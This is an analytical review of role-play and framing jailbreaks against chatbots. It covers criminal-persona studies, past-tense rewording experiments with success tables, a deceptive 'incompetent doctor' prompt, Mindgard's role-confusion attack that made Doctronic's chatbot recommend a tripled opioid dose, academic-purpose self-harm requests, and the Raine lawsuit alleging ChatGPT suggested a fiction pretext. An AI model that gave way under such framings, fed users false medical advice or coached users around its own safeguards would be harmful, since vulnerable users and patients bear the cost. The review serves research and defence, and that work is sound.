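A case like Amira's can follow directly from an operator's instructions. The UFIT CITT prompt tells the chatbot to stay in its role and to check that it has before every reply. It makes no exception for a user who is in distress or needs a direct answer. How often this causes trouble is unknown. Neither VirCo's test messages nor Harada's fixed questions includes a trainee who really needs to stop. Harada's definition of leaving the role would also count a sensible reply to Amira as an error, so a simulator could score full marks for consistency while ignoring her.

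Ben and Amira both claim to have stepped outside the exercise, and the model can't check. If it reveals the diagnosis whenever someone claims to be serious, students will soon learn to make that claim. But the model can step out of character without revealing the diagnosis. It could tell Ben that the interview is paused and that his trainer has the case notes, and tell Amira to get her ankle looked at. Pausing causes the operator almost no trouble, so the model can treat both claims as sincere.

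### When the part is a criminal

Some exercises need an unpleasant character, such as a lying suspect for police trainees to question or a fraudster for bank staff to practise with. In *PRISON*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what models produce in such roles.

GPT-4o rewrote 60 scenes from ten crime films, changing the names, places and other details but keeping the plots. None of the tested models could name the original films. In each scene, the model is addressed as the character and told the situation. In one, a married entrepreneur has crashed into another car after a secret date, and his lover wants to call the police. Half of the runs add an explicit instruction, in this case to stop her and conceal what happened. The model then plays the character for five turns, writing both his private thoughts and what he says.

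GPT-4o read everything, including the thoughts, and checked each spoken sentence for five traits: lying, framing an innocent person, exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, faking emotion, and excusing one's own wrongdoing. The main result is the share of spoken sentences with at least one of these traits.

| Model | With criminal instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7% | 64.7% |
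| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.9% | 56.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 59.7% | 57.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 44.0% |

(The paper's text says that every model exceeded 50%, but its detailed results put the last two below that.)

Wu and colleagues emphasise that models show these traits even without being told to commit a crime. The instruction added only about five points overall. But the scene already casts the model as a man with a crime to hide, so the model is following the story if he lies to the police.

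The study also lacks a baseline for measuring the effect of the role. That would require giving the same models the same car crash in a user's plain request for advice. The study did include a control on everyday topics such as diet and music, where under 0.5% of sentences showed a trait. This is good evidence that the judge doesn't find crime in ordinary text.

Human annotators agreed with 91.6% of the judge's labels in a sample of 6,000. One of the judge's typical mistakes was to label a simple order as psychological manipulation. Manipulation was also the trait it recorded most often, at about 40% of the total, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

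The larger problem is that a character can behave badly without the model giving anyone usable help. The entrepreneur's claim that he was at home all evening counts as a lie, but nobody outside the story can use it. If he gave a willing accomplice accurate instructions for destroying evidence, a real criminal could use them, yet the reply might show none of the five traits because he hasn't lied, faked an emotion or blamed anybody. The score therefore doesn't establish whether a model gives dangerous help.

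Wu and colleagues reasonably reply that addressing the model as "you" also imitates how a real offender might ask it for ideas. They report that when a user asks how to handle a car accident, the models' replies often include advice to hide facts or shift blame. That is more worrying, because the advice would still work without the story. A better test would be to remove the names and setting from each reply and check whether the rest would help someone do the prohibited thing. StrongREJECT's usefulness score would be a good starting point.

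Behavior that counts as safe in a chatbot may be a fault in a training simulator. With the criminal instruction, GPT-4o's share of sentences with a criminal trait fell from 60% in the first turn to 36% in the fifth, as the character began to think about morality and the law. Wu and colleagues treat this as the model moderating itself, but a police trainer would see a simulated suspect who backs down too early to be questioned properly.

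The models were worse at spotting these traits than at acting them out. Given only what a detective would know, they labelled 44% of sentences exactly right when the suspect had a criminal instruction and 48% when he didn't. On a sample of 20 cases, people scored 73.1% and the models 42.5%, though the human score is based on majority votes, which tend to be more accurate than individual judgments. Operators should be careful about using such a model to grade a trainee's questioning of the suspect.

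The operator can let a character behave badly but prohibit it from describing methods that would work in reality. For example, a fraudster who calls a trainee bank clerk has to sound hurried, charming and slightly offended by the security questions, but he never has to explain how he forged his documents.

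## Requests framed as historical reconstruction

A history lesson is sometimes about how a crime was committed, so a chatbot can't always leave out the methods as it can when playing a fraudster in a training exercise. Suppose a pupil studying wartime Britain asks how people forged ration coupons. A short answer covers the shortages, the black market and the penalties. A longer one might also describe the paper, inks and stamps in the order a forger needed them, which would turn the account into a set of instructions even though the pupil's question hasn't changed.

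An old recipe for a poison or an explosive may still work, so an accurate account of how someone once made it can be as dangerous as modern instructions. Some other historical methods are harmless now, such as forging coupons that shops no longer accept. History teachers still have to cover crimes, weapons and propaganda, and a chatbot that refused to discuss them would be useless for teaching much of the twentieth century.

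### The past-tense experiments of 2024

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) asked whether a model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful will explain how people used to do it. The user supplies this historical framing, which doesn't require a persona or story.

They took 100 prohibited requests from a public benchmark, covering ten kinds of harm such as fraud, hacking and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request as a question about the past, 20 times in different words. A request counted as a success if at least one of the 20 versions drew an unsafe reply. The researchers then repeated the experiment with questions about the future. These are the success rates according to GPT-4, their main judge model:

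| Model | Plain request | Future tense, 20 tries | Past tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% |

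Allowing 20 tries per request inflates the figures in the last two columns. The effect is still very large with a single try, which worked on GPT-4o for 57% of past-tense requests and 1% of plain ones. If every past-tense request had a 57% chance of success on each try, nearly all would have succeeded within 20 tries. Twelve never did, so the past tense must work much less well for some requests than for others.

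On most models, putting requests in the past tense worked nearly every time for hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that make them easy to recognize. It also worked less well for very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. A history department should therefore worry more about this technique being used to get general know-how than propaganda.

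The measured success rate also depended on the judge. A Llama 3 judge instructed to count only replies that gave specific details put the success rate of past-tense requests to GPT-4o at 65% instead of 88%.

The future tense is a useful comparison because it changes the grammar without making the question historical. It worked on GPT-4o for 61% of requests, so much of the effect may come from turning a demand for instructions into a general question about what people do. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, the past tense mattered far more, with 53% against 5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat history as more benign. (Their appendix prints the past-tense rewriting instructions where the future-tense ones should be. This is presumably a copying error, since the results are so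 different.)

OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, were not much safer. Summaries of their reasoning sometimes included a warning that a request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because the request referred to the past. This fits the evidence from role-play that a model can recognise harm and still comply. Many answers were too general to be much use, such as a description of how people write a certain kind of article instead of the article itself. OpenAI's input filter for these models blocked 78% of plain requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

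### What further training fixed, and what it cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion next tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. They trained it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything, and measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

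| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The smallest share stopped about two-thirds of the successful jailbreaks and added only three refusals per hundred harmless requests. Raising the share to 5% stopped the rest, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The researchers expect more training data to improve this trade-off.

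The experiment didn't test how often the retrained model refused honest questions about the past, which resemble the new training examples much more closely than other harmless requests do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that developers can make a model look resilient by teaching it to reject anything with the features of a jailbreak, even if the content is harmless. Rejecting text in a cipher hardly affects ordinary users, but rejecting questions in the past tense could make a chatbot much less useful to history pupils.

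Developers can't write a refusal for every wording, so they rely on models to apply what they learn from a few examples to similar requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite research in which safety training carried over from English to other languages, so its failure to carry over to another tense is surprising. They suggest, though they didn't look inside the models to check, that a model represents the same idea in much the same way in two languages but has to represent past and present differently.

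The retraining is better evidence, and it makes the past tense a clear case of mismatched generalisation. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to refuse 50 past-tense requests, its refusals carried over to 50 others, so the model could learn to refuse such requests once it had seen some examples.

Defenses against older attacks didn't protect models from past-tense requests. One such attack adds a string of machine-generated characters to a request. According to the Llama 3 judge, it worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of the time on the newer GPT-4o, while rewriting requests in the past tense worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of the time on GPT-4o. R2D2, a research model specially trained to resist such strings, was the most vulnerable of all the models to past-tense requests.

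### Does the past tense still work?

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, ran the closest later test on text chatbots. They wrote 60 requests about offences familiar in Nigeria, including advance-fee fraud, tampering with electricity meters and making guns by hand. They put each request to three models in English and Hausa, and in several time frames, with one try per version. The English results, as shares of replies that the judge rated unsafe, were:

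| Model | Present tense | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

GPT-5.1's 45-point increase is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 60 requests. Past-tense questions in Hausa worked about as well, drawing unsafe replies 78% to 85% of the time. Unlike in 2024, the future tense gave no advantage over asking directly, and it made Claude and Gemini less likely to give unsafe replies.

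However, these models often answered the plain requests too. The set includes cheating in exams and evading tax, which developers may treat less strictly than explosives. A question about how students used to cheat can also be answered well in general terms, and some of the "unsafe" replies may have been general answers of this kind. According to Said and Sani, the most common failure was usable help presented as an educational look back, but they don't report how many replies were detailed enough to act on.

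Said and Sani used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and it matched human labels on 86.7% of a sample of 270 replies. Most of its errors were unsafe replies rated as safe. It was also more lenient than GPT-4o on replies from Gemini 3 Pro, a related model, rating 26% of them safe compared with GPT-4o's 18%. These errors are much too small to explain the effect of the past tense. Said and Sani cite *TombRaider*, a paper on exploiting models' historical knowledge, as further evidence that models release prohibited material when a request resembles a history lesson.

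Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk in 2026 that using the past tense now works about as rarely as claiming to be writing a novel, but she named no models and cited no test. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, May 2026) reported success with historical wording against three image generators, as judged by GPT-4o, but gave no baseline for plain requests. Image generators and text chatbots have different filters, so historical wording could have stopped working on one but not the other.

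There is some support for Wolfangel's view of familiar disguises. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, including an old persona prompt and a request for an encyclopaedia article, worked less than 0.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Persuasive rewording, which another model wrote afresh for each request, worked 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on the newer Fable 5.1. (A different model wrote the rewordings for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase.)

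Franco didn't test past-tense requests. They are probably more like the fresh rewordings than the fixed disguises, because they have no standard text for a developer to recognise. Schools that run open models also have less reason for optimism. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight of these models, and unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7% under attack. Role-play and template attacks were among the most effective.

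None of this directly contradicts Wolfangel. Said and Sani tested models from late 2025 on a broad set of offences, and she may have had newer chatbots and more dangerous requests in mind. The success rates are also hard to compare because Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 20 tries and Said and Sani allowed one. Nguyen and colleagues found that the number and arrangement of tries can change which of two attacks looks stronger.

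Putting requests in the past tense clearly still worked in late 2025, at least for less serious offences, and Wolfangel's remark is weak evidence that developers have since fixed the problem. Running the original 100 requests on current chatbots, with the same number of tries in each tense, would largely settle the question.

### A chatbot that speaks as historical figures

A historical chatbot can also fail without anyone attacking it. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, describes Historical Figures, an app that let users chat with characters including Adolf Hitler and Joseph Goebbels. The app generated false claims that men such as Goebbels had not been intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews. Euronews (2024) also highlighted conversations with Nazi leaders when UNESCO published the paper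 that June.

In this case the operator supplied the historical framing and users used the app as intended, so the distortion of the historical record was not the result of a jailbreak. Makhortykh separately discusses the danger that users will jailbreak chatbots into denying the Holocaust, and points out that many AI tools have so few safeguards that no jailbreak is needed.

A model that has learned to avoid hateful statements might give a Nazi character a conscience that the real man never had. This is only a possible explanation for what the app did, but if it is right, stronger safety training could make the portrayal less accurate. Removing the restraint might make the Goebbels character more authentic, but it might also produce new Nazi propaganda.

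Makhortykh gives examples of the app's errors but no error rate, and doesn't compare its answers with the same model's answers out of character. The role can't be the only cause of such errors, because chatbots also make them when they aren't playing a role. ChatGPT invented a campaign of mass drownings, apparently by analogy with the real mass shootings. Google's Bard made up quotations from witnesses, and described the 1941 massacres at Liubar, in Ukraine, using details from the better-known killings at Babyn Yar. Role-play adds to the problem because a pupil may believe the historical figure actually said what the chatbot invented.

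Some museums and schools use a safer design. In Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, visitors ask a virtual Holocaust survivor questions, and software picks the most suitable of the survivor's recorded answers. The software can't invent testimony, even if a visitor tries to make it do so, but it may pick an irrelevant clip and can't answer questions the survivor never addressed.

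The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, also advises caution about using role play to teach about the Holocaust, even without a chatbot. In guidance that Makhortykh quotes, it warns that exercises in which learners imagine themselves directly involved can trivialise the events, and that some young people become excited by the Nazis' power.

### A test for history teachers

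Blocking a whole topic works badly. Makhortykh reports that OpenAI's image generator Dall-E filtered the word "Holocaust" but produced misleading pictures when a user described the same events in other words. Such a filter blocks teachers who use the correct term but not users who paraphrase it. Refusals can also be arbitrary. When researchers asked Bard 74 questions about the Holocaust in Ukraine, it declined 1% of them in English and more than 30% in Russian.

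A teacher could instead look at the details in the chatbot's reply and ask two questions about each one:

- Would a pupil understand less about what happened, why it happened or whom it affected without this detail?
- Could someone use this detail to do the same thing today?

A detail belongs in the lesson if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. The reply gave too much detail if removing the names and dates and changing the verbs to the present tense would make the passage read like directions.

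Pupils studying the Gunpowder Plot of 1605 need to know that the plotters rented a cellar under the House of Lords, filled it with barrels of gunpowder and were betrayed by an anonymous letter. Unlike these facts, a recipe for the powder would help a bomber now, and it would not help pupils understand why English Catholics wanted to kill the king.

The test doesn't work when a detail is both necessary for understanding the history and useful for causing harm. To understand why so few countries have built nuclear weapons, a pupil has to know that producing the material is slow and needs enormous plants. A university student needs more engineering detail, and at some depth the explanation would start to help a weapons programme. Leaving out technical detail can also weaken the historical record. When David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier, technical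 evidence about the gas chambers at Auschwitz helped to defeat him.

Propaganda causes a different problem. A new speech in the style of the 1930s contains no instructions, but it could still persuade people if a pupil posted it online. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* scores replies separately for "enablement" and "legitimization", roughly whether they help someone cause harm and whether they make the harm seem acceptable. The teacher's second question covers only enablement. Giving pupils a real speech, with its date, speaker and audience, is usually better than having a chatbot write a new one.

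The test also misses falsehoods. Historical Figures' claims about Goebbels revealed no dangerous method, and a teacher could catch them only by checking the facts. Unless the teacher applies the test to the whole conversation, it also misses a pupil who collects a method piece by piece.

A history teacher may not know which details in a chatbot's reply are dangerous. In a chemical process, the difficult part might be a single temperature that looks like harmless background. If a reply describes such a process, the teacher should ask a colleague in the chemistry department to check it before showing it to the class.

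## Health and crisis advice under an assumed role

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms often have nobody to check the answer with, and may not recognise a bad one. In *The Goofy Game*, Puccio, Castagna and colleagues (2026) studied a role-play prompt that makes chatbots give deliberately bad medical answers, then showed some of the answers to people without medical training.

### A confident doctor who gets treatments wrong

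The prompt tells the model to play a confident but incompetent doctor in a game where it is supposed to mislead the user. In September 2025 the researchers gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They then asked nine questions, chosen by a physician, about conditions ranging from hay fever and insomnia to depression and type 1 diabetes.

An attack counted as successful if the model actively promoted misleading advice instead of refusing or giving a neutral or safe reply. Puccio and colleagues report that the prompt succeeded consistently on all six models, but they give no percentages. They also didn't ask the nine questions outside the game. This missing baseline matters less here than it does for EduGuardBench, because there is no obvious reason a chatbot would mix up reflux treatments when asked plainly. But chatbots do make medical mistakes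 in response to ordinary questions, so some of the wrong answers might have appeared without the game.

The researchers propose that the parts of the prompt support one another. The game gives the model an objective that competes with its safety training, the expert persona gives it an authoritative voice, and the character's incompetence gives it a reason to make mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test the parts separately.

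Another likely reason is that the later questions look harmless. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no reason to refuse a question about insomnia, so it can only refuse the role-play at the start. The persona's mistakes were also supposed to be useless rather than harmful, which may have made the models more likely to comply. But useless medical advice can still do harm, since a patient with type 1 diabetes could die after taking a useless treatment in place of insulin.

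Puccio and colleagues examined whether models that are better at role-play also do better at the game. All six models scored between 9.4 and 10 out of 10 on a standard role-play test, and the scores didn't predict which models' answers people trusted. Grok 4 scored highest but was rarely anyone's first choice, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest and was the favourite on some questions. However, the models were too few and their scores too close to rule out a link.

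The final answers looked professional, and the researchers could detect the deception only by reading the models' written reasoning. Searching the web didn't prevent the deception, because the models sometimes distorted what they found to fit the role. A patient who sees a tidy answer with references would have little reason to doubt it.

### What the participants did

The 22 participants were graduate students with no clinical training. Puccio and colleagues present the study as evidence that people with minimal skill can jailbreak a medical chatbot, but the participants only judged answers that the researchers had already collected. The experiment tested whether people notice bad advice, not whether they can jailbreak a chatbot, though pasting in a prompt obviously takes little skill.

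For each medical question, participants saw four answers produced under the game and chose the most appropriate, or "None of them". They didn't know where the answers came from. The most popular answer, from Gemini 2.5 Pro on reflux, received 59.1% of the votes. At most 5 of the 22 participants (22.7%) rejected all four answers to a question, and on some questions nobody did. Participants admitted that they hadn't checked the online references.

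Random guessing among five options would select "None of them" 20% of the time, so the participants rejected the bad answers about as often as chance, or less. This suggests they couldn't tell the answers were bad. However, the researchers had picked the most plausible answers for each question, and asking for the most appropriate one encourages people to pick something. They included no ordinary answer for comparison, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred good advice.

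Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated how credible each answer would seem to a lay reader. The answers it rated highest scored between 9.0 and 9.6 out of 10, but participants often preferred others. It also rated some of its own answers, so its ratings are a poor substitute for asking people.

The study leaves open who would be harmed. The person who types the prompt knows the doctor is fake, so the danger is to someone who comes later, such as a relative who uses the same conversation or a stranger who finds a "health assistant" built on the prompt. In the second case, the operator sets up the role-play, and the patient may never see the prompt. The researchers used general chatbots, so they didn't test whether a dedicated medical chatbot, with its own instructions and checks, would resist the role-play prompt.

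### The Doctronic case

Doctronic, a health company in New York, runs a public chatbot that interviews patients and can pass them on to a doctor. In January 2026, testers at the security firm Mindgard got it to recommend three times the usual starting dose of an opioid painkiller. They describe the test in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*.

Mindgard's testers used role confusion to make the chatbot treat their messages as part of its own instructions. They then gave it announcements from regulators that don't exist. A language model's training data doesn't cover rule changes made after training, and this chatbot accepted the announcements without checking them. It then repeated false claims about vaccines and gave instructions for making an illegal drug, although the testers lacked the expertise to judge whether the instructions were accurate.

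The opioid recommendation is the most instructive result because it ended up in the clinical note that the chatbot writes for the doctor before a consultation. The testers invented a patient with back pain who asked only for the standard dose. Because the chatbot had already accepted a false standard, its note recommended the tripled dose as ordinary practice. A doctor would probably question a patient who demanded three times the normal amount, but might be less suspicious of a professional-looking note that gives the same figure as routine.

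Mindgard also reports that the false dose carried over into new conversations because the software stored the note and later gave it back to the chatbot as medical history. Doctronic's co-CEO, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News in *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* that the testers had produced unsafe text in a single session and hadn't changed how the system worked for other users. Both claims can be true, because the false information could carry over between one user's conversations without reaching other users.

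According to Mindgard's timeline, the company received the details on 23 January and closed the support request two days later. The testers objected that the problem remained, but the company closed the request again. Mindgard published its account on 3 March.

### The prescribing pilot was a different system

The test attracted attention because Utah had just allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions. Axios, in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, broke the story, and despite its headline reported that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot and not the Utah system. According to Doctronic and the state, the two differ in ways that matter a great deal for this attack:

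| | Public chatbot | Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Gives health advice and writes notes for doctors | Renews existing prescriptions |
| Source of the drug and dose | In Mindgard's test, the conversation | The patient's medical records |
| Controlled drugs, such as opioids | Will discuss them, but Doctronic says it never prescribes them | Excluded |
| Approval of prescriptions | A licensed doctor | A licensed doctor during the first phase |

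The pilot covers about 190 common drugs. It excludes painkillers, ADHD medication and injections, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Pavelle argued that a researcher might persuade the chatbot to say it would change a prescription, but that the chatbot has no power to do so. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his firm couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

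The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took a similar view to the company's. In a status report on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office acknowledged that an outside test had found potential weaknesses. But it judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs without authority. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

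### What the test did and did not show

Mindgard showed that the public chatbot could produce a false clinical recommendation and put it in a note meant for a doctor. Its testers didn't request a prescription or involve a real consultation, so they didn't show that a doctor would have believed the note. They also gave no success rate, and we can't tell from one demonstration how often the method works.

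Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when a well-known product looks easy to break. That is a good reason to be sceptical of how serious it makes the problem sound, but a weaker reason to doubt the outputs themselves. Doctronic didn't claim that the outputs were fabricated, and Pavelle called such behaviour a known property of language models. Doctronic also has an interest in downplaying the problem.

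*Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the separation between the two systems as "reassuring" but not "conclusive", which seems fair. If the pilot takes the drug and dose from medical records, an invented announcement has no obvious way to change either. The remaining weakness is information that only the patient can supply, such as whether a drug has caused side effects. But a patient can lie about this without any role-play, and could lie to a human doctor too.

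Doctronic also has a second AI system that monitors conversations and can intervene. But Mindgard's testers could get back into conversations that the public chatbot's safety filter had closed, so at least one of its barriers was weak. The company's most widely quoted safety figure is that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. These were ordinary urgent-care cases, so the figure has little bearing on how well the system resists attempts to mislead it.

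This was only partly a role-play jailbreak, because the operator had already assigned the chatbot the role of a doctor and the testers didn't change it. They changed what the chatbot was told about who was speaking and what the rules were. A stronger instruction to stay in character wouldn't have helped, since even a conscientious doctor following false rules would recommend the wrong dose. Checking every dose against an outside drug database would probably have caught the error.

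### After the test

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only afterwards. State officials refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In the second phase, doctors would review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and in the third they would check only a random sample.

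According to *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare), the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors initially agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the company could adjust the system to approve more. These figures come from Doctronic's own doctors and ordinary patients, so they are weak evidence about deliberate manipulation. The state has since started an independent review and set up a working group with the medical board.

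Utah has also moved beyond renewals. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that in October the state allowed another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with doctors overseeing it. Acne is a fairly low-risk place to start, but a first prescription has no earlier one to check it against, so one of Doctronic's main arguments for its pilot's safety wouldn't apply.

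### Academic questions after a stated intention

In the Doctronic test, the chatbot accepted false claims about the outside world. A claim about the user's own purpose is even harder to check. *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (Schoene and Canca, 2025) examines what happens when a user states an intention to self-harm or die by suicide, then presents the same inquiry as academic or hypothetical without withdrawing the original statement.

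The researchers, both at Northeastern University in Boston, wrote one series of messages about self-harm and another about suicide. They tried both on six chatbots:

| Chatbot | Self-harm | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, paid | Safeguards failed | Safeguards failed |
| ChatGPT-4o, free | Safeguards held | Safeguards held |
| Perplexity AI | Safeguards failed | Safeguards failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Safeguards failed | Safeguards held |
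| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Safeguards failed | Safeguards held |
| Pi | Safeguards held | Safeguards held |

Four of the six chatbots failed on self-harm and two on suicide. The paper's introduction says that five failed on at least one of the two, which doesn't match these results. The two failures on suicide were the most serious, because the chatbots gave detailed information tailored to an individual. A practising doctor reviewed the chatbots' claims and confirmed that they could contribute to a death.

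The researchers acknowledge that they had no formal threshold for failure, and some of the other results are debatable. They count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as failing on self-harm, but say it gave only general academic information without explicit methods. Gemini went further but refused to produce the detailed list they asked for. A stricter definition of failure would therefore make the self-harm results look better, though it would not excuse the responses from the paid version of ChatGPT or Perplexity.

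Each conversation began with a direct request, which gives the study a partial baseline. The chatbots generally directed the user to help at first, and some responded differently once the user stated an academic purpose. This is good evidence that a stated purpose can matter, but the researchers also kept asking for more detail over several messages, and they didn't test equal persistence without the research claim. In the self-harm conversation, Perplexity started giving general information before any academic claim, so the framing can't explain all of its behaviour.

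It is also unclear why the paid version of ChatGPT-4o failed both tests and the free version passed both. The versions may have had different safeguards, or the chatbot may have answered differently by chance. Repeating each conversation many times would help distinguish these explanations. All six products date from 2025 or earlier.

Schoene and Canca suggest that the failures occurred because the chatbots either failed to retain the user's original intention or gave more weight to the new academic purpose. They consider the first explanation unlikely because the chatbots retained other parts of the conversation. In either case, they argue, a stated intention to cause serious harm should trigger a safety response that is much harder to undo. A new reason for asking is not evidence that the danger has passed.

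This recommendation is persuasive when someone has disclosed an intention. Schoene and Canca admit that it does not address a person who conceals their intention and claims to be a researcher from the start. That person's message may look exactly like one from a psychology student.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in California alleges that a chatbot itself suggested such a pretext. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

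*OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (eWeek) reported that Adam got past ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his requests as material for writing or world-building, a workaround the chatbot itself had suggested. *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death* (The Shortcut) attributes the claim to his parents, and no court has established that it is true.

If the allegation is correct, the chatbot itself supplied the frame, rather than the operator, an attacker or the user. This could happen because chatbots often soften a refusal by mentioning related requests they can help with. Such an offer is useful to a novelist who has phrased a question badly, but it shows someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts how to get around the refusal. A chatbot should therefore stop offering exceptions once a user has given reason for concern, even if it would still offer them to other people.

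Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. The family also alleges that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If these claims are right, the conversations continued even though the system had flagged many of the messages, so failure to detect the danger wasn't the main problem.

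In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint, which had alleged reckless indifference, to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. Their summary of the changes, *News Alert* (2025), alleges that the company twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the suit, which Thubron described in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blamed misuse and unauthorised use of the product, and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also said that the complaint quoted selectively from Adam's conversations, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot that people he asked for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and argued that Adam had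 used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

OpenAI's argument about misuse would be harder to defend if ChatGPT had offered Adam the writing pretext than if he had devised it himself to defeat the safeguards. The conversations OpenAI submitted to the court are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account against the full record.

### The case and the changes since

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with other suits over ChatGPT. The suits numbered 12 in all according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and 13 according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Different plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information about harming themselves, according to the National Law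 Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers for the plaintiffs expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last years. On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October. None of these procedural steps establishes whether the allegations are true.

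On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it planned to add parental controls and was exploring a network of licensed professionals who could respond to users through ChatGPT, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). The company also promised better safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services. It said GPT-5, released that month, was less likely than GPT-4o to flatter users or encourage emotional reliance.

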